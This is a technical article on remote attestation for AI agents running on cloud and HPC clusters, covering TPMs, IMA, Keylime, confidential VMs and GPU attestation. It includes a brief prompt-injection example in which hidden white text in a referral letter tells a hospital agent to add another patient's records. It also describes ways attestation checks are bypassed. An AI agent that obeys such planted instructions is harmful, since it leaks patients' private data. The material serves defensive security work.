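# Remote attestation of AI platforms and agents in multi-cluster cloud and HPC environments

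## What remote attestation is and who takes part

In remote attestation, a computer sends signed evidence about its hardware and software to a distant party, which checks the evidence before trusting the computer with data, keys or work.

A hospital might want an AI agent (a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps) to read patient records and draft discharge letters. The agent would run on a rented server with GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, in a data centre that nobody from the hospital will visit. The hospital can encrypt the records on the network and on disk, but they are unencrypted in the server's memory while the agent works on them, and the administrator of an ordinary server can read that memory. The hospital also has to trust the provider about which software is running on the server.

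Attestation gives the hospital evidence it can check instead of relying on that assurance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) mentions nearly the same case, in which a healthcare system withholds records from a machine whose state it cannot confirm. The document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It defines roles and messages and leaves the data formats, chips and protocols to others.

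### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. There is no known practical way to build two files that share a hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. A 32-byte hash can therefore stand in for a disk image of many gigabytes, and changing one byte of the image changes the hash. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that the machine records where software running later cannot erase it.

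Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. To show whose key it is, a certificate provides a signed statement that the public key belongs to a given device or organisation. Certificates form chains, in which a chip maker's main key signs an intermediate key, which signs the key inside one particular processor. The hospital then needs only the chip maker's public key in advance to check any of the maker's processors.

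The checks in remote attestation end at roots of trust, the hardware and keys whose correctness everyone else has to assume. Nothing measures the first code that a processor runs, and no higher key certifies the chip maker's main key.

Signatures alone do not stop replays. An attacker who takes over a server in June could present evidence that the server signed and stored in March, when it was still clean. To prevent this, the checking party first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the server must include in what it signs. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, so the signature must be newer than the nonce.

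### Secure boot, measured boot and TEEs

While a server starts, secure boot blocks unapproved software from running. Measured boot instead hashes each component before starting it and stores the hashes, typically in a security chip called a TPM. It does not block anything, so a server with measured boot alone will still start malware, but it will record the malware's hash.

The hospital needs the record because it cannot rely on secure boot, which enforces a list controlled by the machine's owner, and here the owner is the party in doubt. Secure boot also works only locally. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns administrators that secure boot cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider, and that a working TPM does not imply that secure boot is on. The guidance also describes BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. Infected machines still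 showed secure boot as active and enforcing, even though they had lost access to the lists it enforces from the bootloader onwards.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operator and operating system should be unable to read or alter. It adds protection that a boot record cannot, since even an accurate record does not stop an administrator from reading memory later. The industry definition, in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), requires "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use, or change the code. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, explains that the processor keeps the TEE's contents encrypted in main memory, decrypts data as it enters the processor, and encrypts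 the results on their way out. No software outside the TEE can obtain the key. Intel's older SGX design protects part of one program this way. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer, several of which can share one server), which is then called a confidential VM.

Protecting the records requires both a TEE and attestation, because even the right program exposes them to the host if it runs outside a TEE, and the wrong program inside a genuine TEE can send them to the attacker. ANSSI points out that the program that starts inside a TEE arrives unencrypted, so it cannot carry any secrets. Keys and records must be delivered after somebody has checked the evidence.

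### Five roles and two message patterns

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among five main roles.

| Role | What it contributes | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence about itself | The confidential VM that runs the agent, with its GPUs |
| Verifier | A signed attestation result, after checking the evidence | An attestation service that the hospital trusts |
| Relying party | The decision to act | The hospital's gateway, which sends or withholds records |
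| Endorser | A guarantee that the hardware measures, signs and keeps keys properly | The makers of the processor and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | The measurements to expect | The company that built the agent's software; the chip makers, for firmware |

One organisation can fill several roles. The endorser and reference value provider are separate roles because a chip maker does not know what a discharge-letter agent should hash to, and a software company cannot vouch for a chip. The attester itself has two parts, one that measures and one that is measured. Isolation has to keep the measured part from tampering with the measuring part, or a compromised program could falsify its own measurements.

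The verifier first compares the evidence with reference values and endorsements under its own policy, and the relying party then applies a second policy to the verifier's result. The second stage matters because an endorsement covers every chip of a model, so an attacker who buys the same processor and runs the same software on it at home can produce equally valid evidence. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want only its own laptops on its network, even if other laptops are healthy.

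The messages can take two routes. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to the hospital, much as a traveller gets a passport from one office and shows it at many borders. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer asks others to check a job applicant's claims.

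With passports, the hospital never handles raw evidence, which differs from vendor to vendor and may contain sensitive details of the server. It needs to understand only the format of the result. The cost is age. If the clocks agree, the hospital can accept a request at time *t*<sub>request</sub> only while

*t*<sub>request</sub> − *t*<sub>result</sub> < *T*,

where *t*<sub>result</sub> is the moment the verifier issued its result and *T* is a limit that the hospital chooses. An attacker who takes over the server just after the verifier's check has up to *T* to use the old passport. A background check with a new nonce for every connection shortens that window, but then the verifier has to be reachable each time, and with thousands of servers it becomes a busy place.

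Both patterns are in commercial use for AI. *Remote Attestation*, documentation from the language-model company Cohere, describes one service with two routes. For servers with AMD processors, a program on the customer's own premises sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, but uses an NVIDIA service for the GPU. The verifier and relying party therefore share a machine. Servers with Intel processors get a token from Intel Trust Authority, a verification service run by Intel, and the token is valid for only a few minutes. Intel then both vouches for the processor and judges the evidence. It offers customers proof that the service runs unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel's own SGX enclaves, so a customer who doubts Intel gains little from it.

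### Clusters and schedulers

So far the hospital has dealt with one server. In practice it rents capacity on a cluster, and software decides which machine does the work.

Most cloud clusters run Kubernetes. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a control plane plus a set of worker machines, called nodes, that run applications in containers (programs packaged with the files they need). Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a scheduler in the control plane assigns each pod to a node. If a node fails, a replacement pod may start on another node, so the hospital's agent may end up on a machine that the hospital has never checked. In NVIDIA's design for confidential AI on Kubernetes, the ordinary scheduler still places the pods, but each confidential pod runs inside its own small confidential VM. This lets the operator decide where the agent runs without being able to look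 inside it.

High-performance computing (HPC) clusters, which include supercomputers, work differently. Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, describes their core as a pool of compute nodes on high-speed networks, built to run parallel jobs at scale, with separate zones for user access, management and data storage. A user submits a job that needs, perhaps, 64 nodes for six hours, and it waits in a queue until the scheduler can allocate them. The nodes usually run the computing centre's own operating system installation, and another user's job may have finished on them a minute before. Each of the 64 nodes is an attester, and a single compromised node can leak any data that reaches it.

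The verifier should preferably run on separate machines from the ones it checks. Red Hat tells customers to install its Trustee verifier on a separate cluster in a trusted environment, in *Chapter 1. Discover* of the Trustee guide.

### What a valid result establishes

Suppose the verifier receives measurement *M* and its own nonce *N*, signed with a key that a manufacturer's certificate assigns to hardware of type *H*. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the three checks: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. If all three pass, this much follows:

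> After the verifier issued nonce *N*, a key held by hardware of type *H* signed a statement that the machine had recorded measurement *M*.

The cryptography behind remote attestation is strong, but there are usually easier attacks than forging the evidence. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that an attacker who could forge attestation evidence could also forge signatures in the underlying signature scheme.

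*An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) gives the example of a virus checker. Someone asks a remote machine to scan itself and return the signed result with a nonce. Even with a valid signature and a fresh nonce, a clean result is worthless if an attacker has replaced the checker. An isolated component should therefore measure the checker before it runs. If the measurement came later, an active attacker could do damage and then restore the original files before they were measured.

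To get from the sentence above to "my data is safe", the hospital has to assume a good deal more:

- The signing key exists only inside the hardware. ANSSI notes that keys have leaked before, through attacks on the chips.
- *M* covers all the code that can touch the records. In current confidential VMs, the host can add memory after start-up that the measurement does not reflect, and the cloud provider often supplies firmware that the customer cannot review.
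- The software behind *M* deserves trust. In Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the industry body behind the TPM standard argues that a software hash means something only once it is tied to something like an audit.
- Nothing important has changed since the measurement. The nonce dates the signature, and the machine may have taken *M* at start-up weeks earlier.
- The machine that signed is the machine at the other end of the connection. On its own, the evidence shows that such a machine exists somewhere.
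- Nobody has tampered with the verifier's policy or its reference values.
- The TEE's isolation holds, including against side channels, which reveal secrets through timing, power use or patterns of memory access.
- The approved software, working as built, does not itself give the records away. An agent that writes every prompt to an unprotected log passes attestation perfectly well.

### The adversaries

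How safe these assumptions are depends on the attacker. The mildest case is a curious operator, such as a cloud company employee who looks through a memory dump. Memory encryption protects well against this, and ANSSI recommends enabling confidential VMs for this kind of protection even where nobody checks the attestation.

A compromised host is a harder case. The attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) and actively uses that control, for instance by injecting unexpected interrupts into the confidential VM to alter what its programs do. Cohere's *Security Model* lists a malicious host among the threats that its design should withstand. ANSSI accepts that this is the purpose of the technology but judges it not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, because researchers have regularly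 bypassed the protections over ten years. The two positions are compatible, since Cohere describes a design goal and ANSSI describes the track record. The track record should count for more for a hospital that expects its provider to attack it, and ANSSI's advice in that case is to find another provider or use its own hardware.

Published threat models disagree about whether TEEs should protect against an attacker with physical access, who can tap the wiring between processor and memory or plug in a device. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts such basic physical attacks as in scope and excludes only long or invasive ones, such as work with an electron microscope. According to ANSSI, the hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets. The vendors' narrower scope is the better basis for planning, because they build the chips. No TEE protects against a manufacturer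 that leaks or misuses its own keys, and none can guarantee that the service keeps running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can still delete the pod or block the network.

The last adversary uses prompt injection, which requires no access to the server. For example, an attacker can write instructions in white text on the white background of a referral letter, where no doctor will see them, telling the agent to add another patient's history to its reply. Bicakci, who plans for the same attack in grant applications, screens documents before the model reads them but still considers the problem unsolved. If the hospital's agent follows the hidden instructions, its evidence remains valid because it is still approved software running in a genuine TEE.

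## How a server's software is measured and signed for

A customer can get signed evidence about a server's software in two ways. A TPM can record what a physical machine loaded as it started, or the processor can measure a confidential VM and sign the result directly. Both methods use the same rule to build up the record.

### Measured boot with a TPM

A TPM holds platform configuration registers (PCRs), 24 for each hash function it supports according to SUSE (2025). Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, which replaces the content with

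new register = *H*(old register ‖ measurement),

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The boot registers start at zero when the machine powers on, and only a restart resets them.

The first firmware code hashes the rest of the firmware and extends a register with the result. The firmware then hashes the bootloader, extends a register and starts the bootloader, which does the same for the operating system's kernel. At each step the running component also adds an entry to an event log in ordinary memory, noting what it measured. Since every component is hashed into a register before it runs, a malicious bootloader can misreport the kernel it loads but cannot remove its own hash from the register.

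Real register values are at least 40 hexadecimal digits long, so a toy version is easier to follow. Suppose measurements are numbers from 0 to 100 and the extend rule is

new = (7 × old + measurement) mod 101,

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The approved firmware measures 12, the bootloader 34 and the kernel 56.

| Events, in order | After event 1 | After event 2 | Final value |
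|---|---|---|---|
| Approved boot: 12, 34, 56 | 12 | 17 | 74 |
| Changed bootloader: 12, 35, 56 | 12 | 18 | 81 |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped: 12, 56, 34 | 12 | 39 | 4 |

The changed bootloader alters the final value even though the kernel is the same, because each result feeds into the next. Swapping two events also changes the final value, whereas the sum of the measurements would be 102 in either order.

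The toy rule gives no protection. An attacker whose bootloader has left the register at 18 can solve 7 × 18 + *x* = 74 (mod 101) to get *x* = 49, then report a fake third event of 49 to return the register to the approved value of 74. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an *x* with SHA-256.

### The quote and the replay

The verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM returns a quote, a signed statement containing the nonce and a hash of those registers' values. The machine also sends its event log, because the register values alone would show only that something had changed.

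The log needs no protection of its own because the verifier can check it against the quote. The verifier starts from zero, applies the extend rule to every entry, and compares the final value with the one in the quote. In the toy example, an attacker might edit the log to change the bad bootloader's 35 to 34. The replay would then end at 74, which doesn't match the 81 signed by the TPM. If the final values match, the verifier compares the individual entries with its reference values.

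The signature involves two keys. The manufacturer installs an endorsement key in each TPM and certifies it. The TPM then creates an attestation key, which can sign quotes but not text an attacker has written to look like a quote. Liam Wisehart's essay *Remote Attestation* (2026) explains how a verifier links the two keys. Because the endorsement key can only decrypt, the verifier encrypts a secret with its public half, and a machine that returns the secret shows that it controls that TPM.

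This does not establish which server the TPM is in. According to *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, the manufacturer's certificate contains nothing that identifies the surrounding machine. The buyer has to record separately which TPM is in which server, for instance in an inventory that matches server names to keys.

The TPM also cannot check whether a log entry is true or which program sent it, so the verifier has to trust the firmware that starts the chain. In the example server described in Keylime's documentation, a baseboard management controller (a small separate computer on the motherboard) authenticates that firmware before it runs. The documentation advises verifiers to check the bootloader's hash in the log even when secure boot is on. An old bootloader with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, but the verifier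 can recognize it by its hash.

### Files opened after boot

Measured boot stops at the kernel, but most of the software the hospital cares about starts later, including the program that runs the language model, the agent's tools and the remote login service. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which *PDRIMA* (2025) dates to 2004, continues the record. When a program asks the kernel to run a file, IMA first hashes the file, then adds the hash and the path to a list and extends PCR 10. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes the list's first entry, boot_aggregate, as a hash of the boot registers that ties the list to the preceding boot. IMA is part of the kernel, so its list is only as trustworthy as the kernel whose hash appears in the boot log.

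A policy determines which files IMA measures. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested a broad policy covering every executed file and every file read by root, the administrator account. Compiling the Linux kernel as root, which opens a huge number of files, was not noticeably slower under this policy. Processing the list of measurements can take longer than producing it. On a desktop with about 8,000 entries, typical after a few hours of use, *TPM-Attest* took 12.2 seconds to read the list and build a hash tree from it. Repeat runs took 0.18 seconds because the program processed only new entries.

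IMA records a file as it was when a program opened it, so the list may not match the file's current contents. The TPM accepts measurements from any program, so an attacker with sufficient privileges can add false entries. This does little harm when the list is used to find forbidden files, because the attacker cannot remove the genuine entries.

### Keylime across a fleet

Somebody has to request and check this evidence on every machine. Keylime, which according to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and now has Red Hat's support, does this with an agent program on each machine and two central services, a registrar and a verifier. (A Keylime agent has nothing to do with AI.) A check runs like this:

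1. The agent sends the TPM's endorsement key, its certificate and an attestation key to the registrar.
2. An administrator enrols the machine with the verifier and supplies a policy, which lists acceptable boot measurements and file hashes.
3. The verifier sends the agent a nonce and the numbers of the registers it wants.
4. The agent returns the quote, the boot log and the IMA list.
5. The verifier checks the signature, replays both logs and compares their entries with the policy.

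The verifier repeats the last three steps at intervals. If a machine fails a check, the verifier sends a revocation notice, and other systems can respond by withdrawing the machine's network or disk keys. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reports a test in which a server ran a script that was missing from the policy. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the server lost its network access after about three seconds.

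Keeping the policy correct is the hard part. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The same experiments also revealed five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Administrators can reduce false alarms with an exclude list, but Keylime ignores changes to any file that matches the list, so an attacker who can write to an excluded directory can run a program from there and still pass. Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign raised this problem with the IMA developers in February 2025. IMA's own policy can also skip entire filesystems, and he argued that tools outside the kernel may not be able to close all the resulting gaps.

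Shared Kubernetes nodes add another difficulty because IMA keeps one list for the whole machine, which mixes entries from different customers' containers. In *Kubernetes Pods Remote Attestation*, Zaritto (2024) found no standard framework for attesting containers and built a framework for individual pods. It requires a modified Linux kernel on every worker node.

### AMD SEV-SNP

A confidential VM, which also keeps the host's administrators out of its memory, gets its evidence from the processor instead of a TPM.

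On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the processor chip with its own firmware, measures the VM's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, it hashes together the current digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions to get the next digest (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). This is the extend rule with more fields. The final 48-byte digest is the launch measurement, and loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses would change it.

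Once the VM is running, software inside it can request a signed report of about one kilobyte. Besides the launch measurement and some settings (debug mode, for instance, must be off), the report contains two items that matter for almost every use:

- REPORT_DATA is 64 bytes that the VM chooses. It usually holds the verifier's nonce, or a hash that covers the nonce and a public key created inside the VM. The firmware signs these bytes without interpreting them, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, stress. A valid report therefore does not show that the VM generated the key well, or that nobody else has a copy.
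- The TCB version gives the version numbers of the Secure Processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. AMD's newer processors add a fifth component.

The Secure Processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from secrets fused into the chip and from the TCB version, so every chip has its own key and gets a new one with each firmware update. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and TCB version. If a verifier requires a TCB version in which AMD has fixed a flaw, a server on older firmware should be unable to produce the matching signature. This protection fails if someone extracts the fused secrets, as researchers have done with one generation of AMD chips. After an update, the server may keep signing with the previous version's key for a while, because AMD needs time to publish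 new certificates. The report lists both the running version and the version used to derive the key.

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that the launch measurement typically includes only the VM's virtual firmware, not the operating system. Measured direct boot extends it to the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small temporary filesystem used during start-up) and the kernel's command line. The host's virtualisation software writes hashes of these components into a table inside the firmware image, and the firmware checks each component against the table before using it. The host is untrusted, but its tampering would be detected because a wrong hash either changes the launch measurement or fails the firmware's check. The main disk can also be covered if the measured boot files include a single root hash against which the kernel checks every disk block it reads.

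By default, a malicious host can still start a modified VM, and the customer finds out only from the report. Asad and colleagues describe an optional identity block that prevents this. The VM's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor aborts the launch if the actual one differs.

### Intel TDX

Intel divides the record between one fixed value and four registers that can grow. The TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, computes the fixed value, called MRTD, while it builds the VM. MRTD covers the virtual firmware and never changes afterwards. Software inside the VM then extends the run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, using the same rule as a TPM, with SHA-384 as the hash function. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, match them to TPM registers:

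| What the register records | TPM | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Firmware settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR0 | None |
| Kernel, initial RAM disk, boot parameters | PCRs 2–5 | RTMR1 | None |
| Applications | PCRs 8–15 | RTMR2 | None |
| Reserved | None | RTMR3 | None |

SEV-SNP has no run-time registers. Software in the VM can commit to things the launch measurement leaves out by putting their hash in REPORT_DATA, but it sets that field anew for each report, so the field does not accumulate a record as a register does. On TDX, software determines by convention which measurements go in each run-time register. Eisoldt and colleagues put those of the initial RAM disk and the command line in RTMR2 rather than RTMR1, so a verifier has to know which layout a given VM follows.

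At the request of software in the VM, the TDX module produces a local report containing the registers, the platform's security version numbers and 64 bytes supplied by the VM. A message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum made with a secret key, protects the report, and only software on the same machine can check it. The TDX module cannot sign the report for outsiders, so the host passes it to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave. The quoting enclave checks the MAC, so the host can withhold the report but cannot alter it undetected. The quoting enclave then signs the report, which is now called a quote. A second Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key specific to that platform, for which Intel issues a certificate.

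All remote evidence from TDX thus depends on the quoting enclave, which signs it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) excluded that enclave from its scope.

### Virtual TPMs

A cloud provider cannot give each of a server's VMs its own TPM chip, so it gives each one a virtual TPM (vTPM), a program that behaves like a TPM. Everything in the section on quotes also applies to vTPMs, but a vTPM's signature is only as trustworthy as the program that produces it and the machine that runs that program.

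The provider's hypervisor usually runs the vTPM. No certification programme exists for vTPMs, and according to Keylime's documentation, customers typically have to trust the provider that one works correctly. Eisoldt and colleagues report that the vTPM's permanent memory is usually a file on the host. Providers often encrypt this file, but encryption alone does not stop someone from tampering with it or restoring an old copy. Such a vTPM can reveal that an intruder has altered the customer's VM, but it gives no protection against a dishonest provider.

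The vTPM can instead run inside the confidential VM. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, and a small module at the top level can host a vTPM that neither the provider nor the VM's own operating system can alter. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) implements one and uses it with Keylime. The launch measurement covers the module, AMD's signature covers the measurement, and the vTPM then records what the operating system loads. This provides the run-time registers that SEV-SNP lacks. The vTPM has no permanent storage, so its keys change at each restart and the verifier must obtain the new ones. The verifier must also confirm that the vTPM and the measured VM belong together, since a malicious hypervisor could clone the VM and mix quotes from the two copies.

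Commercial services often fall between the two. On Azure, Microsoft puts its own layer, OpenHCL, between the VM and the hypervisor. According to Keylime's documentation, the security of this layer and its vTPM still depends on a feature of Microsoft's hypervisor. Google Cloud's attestation service relies on a vTPM for AMD SEV and on the TDX module for Intel machines, and Google also maintains the reference values and acts as verifier. A hospital that uses this service on AMD hardware trusts Google for nearly everything, although open-source tools let it fetch hardware reports directly. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider keeps control of some critical part of the trusted software, which conflicts with the claim that customers no longer have to trust the provider.

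### Coverage, trust and cost

| | TPM with measured boot and IMA | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The host's firmware, bootloader and kernel, plus files opened later | The VM's initial contents, plus anything its software adds to run-time registers |
| Who must be trusted | The TPM's maker, the host's software and its administrators | The processor's maker, the software in the VM, and whoever has physical custody of the server |
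| Who is excluded from the TCB | Nobody who legitimately runs the host | The hypervisor, the host's operating system, its administrators and other customers |

A TPM works well for a company that owns its servers and wants to detect tampering. The hospital needs a confidential VM, and even then it must still trust the provider to some extent. Asad and colleagues note that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and maintains the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed to protect the VM from a hostile hypervisor, but that protection depends on the company not attacking the chips.

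Confidential VMs slow down computation slightly. On an AMD server, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured an overhead of 0.77% for matrix arithmetic and about 3% for an in-memory database. Programs that make heavy use of disks and networks slow down more, because the VM has to copy data through buffers it shares with the host.

Producing the evidence also takes time. A table in *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives 10 ms for an SEV-SNP attestation and 15 ms for a vTPM, with another 7 and 11 ms respectively for verification. Elsewhere the paper reports about 1 ms for SEV and 300 ms for a TPM, but it defines these figures as the time the attestation server took to process evidence it had already received, so they don't measure how fast either chip produces it. The "300 ms" should probably read 300 microseconds, because according to the same sentence SEV reports took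 longer to verify than TPM quotes, and an earlier passage puts average verification for TPM machines below 0.3 ms.

Newer measurements vary widely. The last row comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), which timed a VM together with its GPU.

| What was timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP report | 4.4 ms | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* |
| TDX attestation on Google Cloud | 0.05 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
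| TDX attestation on the researchers' own server | 1.1 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
| vTPM quote | 0.3 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
| Hardware TPM quote | 0.55 s | Rezabek and colleagues |
| Quote from a TPM built into processor firmware | 2.1 s | *TPM-Attest* |
| TDX VM with an NVIDIA H200 GPU | 1.16 s | *EnclaveX* |

Rezabek and colleagues attribute the roughly 20-fold difference between their two TDX figures to host configuration and possibly caching, so the setup can matter more than the choice of technology. None of these delays is serious for a check at the start of a long job, but they matter for a busy service that requests new evidence for every connection. The AMD processor handles report requests one at a time, so at 4.4 ms each it can produce at most about 230 reports per second.

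### What the measurements miss

Suppose the hospital's agent is a Python program that a server starts with the command "python agent.py". The kernel executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data. An IMA policy that covers only executed files records the interpreter's hash, which is the same whatever the script does. The broader policy from the bare-metal tests would also record the script's hash, but only if root reads the script. Code that arrives over the network and is loaded directly into the interpreter's memory never becomes a file, so IMA doesn't hash it.

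A confidential VM's launch measurement also doesn't cover anything loaded after start-up. The model's weights may be on a separate disk, and the agent may download its instructions, its list of permitted tools and the address of its log server each morning. Changing that address could send patient data to a stranger without changing the launch measurement. Developers can partly address this by having measured code hash each downloaded file and extend a run-time register with the hash before using the file. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) does this on Intel TDX, where the register RTMR3 records the configuration of the program that attests individual pods. The verifier then needs a reference value for every permitted configuration, so this method is impractical for patient records and prompts, which change too often.

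Approved code can also be faulty. A backdoored image that someone has put on the approved list passes every check. An attacker who exploits a bug in an approved network service can take over the running process without changing any files, and detecting that requires run-time checks of memory as well as files. After the developers publish a fix, the old version's hash remains valid until someone removes it from the reference values.

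## How GPUs and multi-GPU servers are attested

The hospital's language model runs mostly on a GPU, which CPU reports do not cover. A TDX quote or SEV-SNP report describes a VM's memory and start-up software, while the GPU is a separate computer with its own processors, firmware and memory. It connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices, and the host decides which GPU to attach to which VM. While the model runs, its weights and the patient records are unencrypted inside the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) lists what a hostile host could try: install other firmware on the GPU, move it between VMs, detach and reattach it, or tap the link. None of these attacks would change the VM's launch measurement.

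A GPU report is not enough on its own, because anyone who takes over the confidential VM also controls the GPU. Intel (2026) warns in the documentation for its verification service that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because it relies on the VM to set up the encrypted channel and send it data.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space in four-byte steps. 99.78% of the locations returned zeros, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what those registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the registers need to stay readable.

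### From the fused key to the READY state

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key, much as a new TCB version does on an AMD processor.

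The driver in the VM communicates with the GPU over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). With this industry standard, a device can prove its identity, agree on encryption keys and return signed measurements. On an H100 the procedure runs as follows:

1. The driver opens an SPDM session, in which it and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from this secret to protect the different kinds of traffic between them.
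2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's certificate status service, which uses a protocol called OCSP, whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
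4. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
5. The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. For each of them the verifier downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a list of reference values signed by NVIDIA, and compares it with the report.
6. If everything matches, software in the VM can switch the GPU to the READY state, and programs can then run on it.

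The READY state keeps the VM from using an unchecked GPU, but it gives the hospital little assurance because a program inside the VM sets it. The hospital has to confirm from the VM's own measurements that this program is the approved one.

In step 5, "driver" means the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply adds that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, and a user in the thread reports loading a modified one and still passing the check. The kernel driver holds the session keys, so a modified one could leak everything the VM sends to the GPU, even when the GPU's evidence is valid. The CPU side therefore has to measure the driver, for instance through the root hash of the VM's disk.

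The revocation check in step 3 also matters more than it would for a website. In Intel's sample results, the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999, while the manifests' certificates expire in 2027. If a GPU's key leaks, expiry won't invalidate its certificate in any useful time, so NVIDIA has to revoke it and verifiers have to check for the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference for the fields in a verification result, includes a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has put on hold and a field showing whether the GPU's debug facilities are on. A relying party can test both in its own policy.

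### Local or remote verification

A customer can run these checks with a local verifier inside the VM or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison runs | In the confidential VM | On NVIDIA's servers |
| What comes out | A verdict from software in the VM | A token signed by NVIDIA |
| What the user must trust | The verifier program in the VM, and NVIDIA's certificates, manifests and revocation answers | NVIDIA, for all of its data and for the comparison |
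| NVIDIA services that must be reachable | Manifests and certificate status | NRAS |

With NRAS, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier. Local verification removes NVIDIA only from the verifier role, so a dishonest NVIDIA could still sign a manifest that approves bad firmware. An outsider also has little reason to trust a local verdict unless the VM's measurements cover the verifier program.

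The choice has more effect on reliability. Intel's service normally forwards GPU evidence to NRAS, and if NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, even when the CPU evidence is fine. The nonce can also expire during a long delay. Intel now offers the option to run NVIDIA's comparison locally, but this still requires manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### Eight GPUs in one server

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's direct NVLink connections through switch chips called NVSwitches. Every GPU has its own identity key, so a server with eight GPUs produces eight reports. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in one request and returns an overall verdict along with details for each GPU. In one of Intel's examples, the first GPU passes and the second fails because its firmware doesn't match the manifests, so the overall verdict is a failure. Intel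 suggests the customer could take the failing GPU offline. If the hospital's model is spread over all eight GPUs, the hospital should withhold the records until the failing one is offline, since any of the GPUs could expose data.

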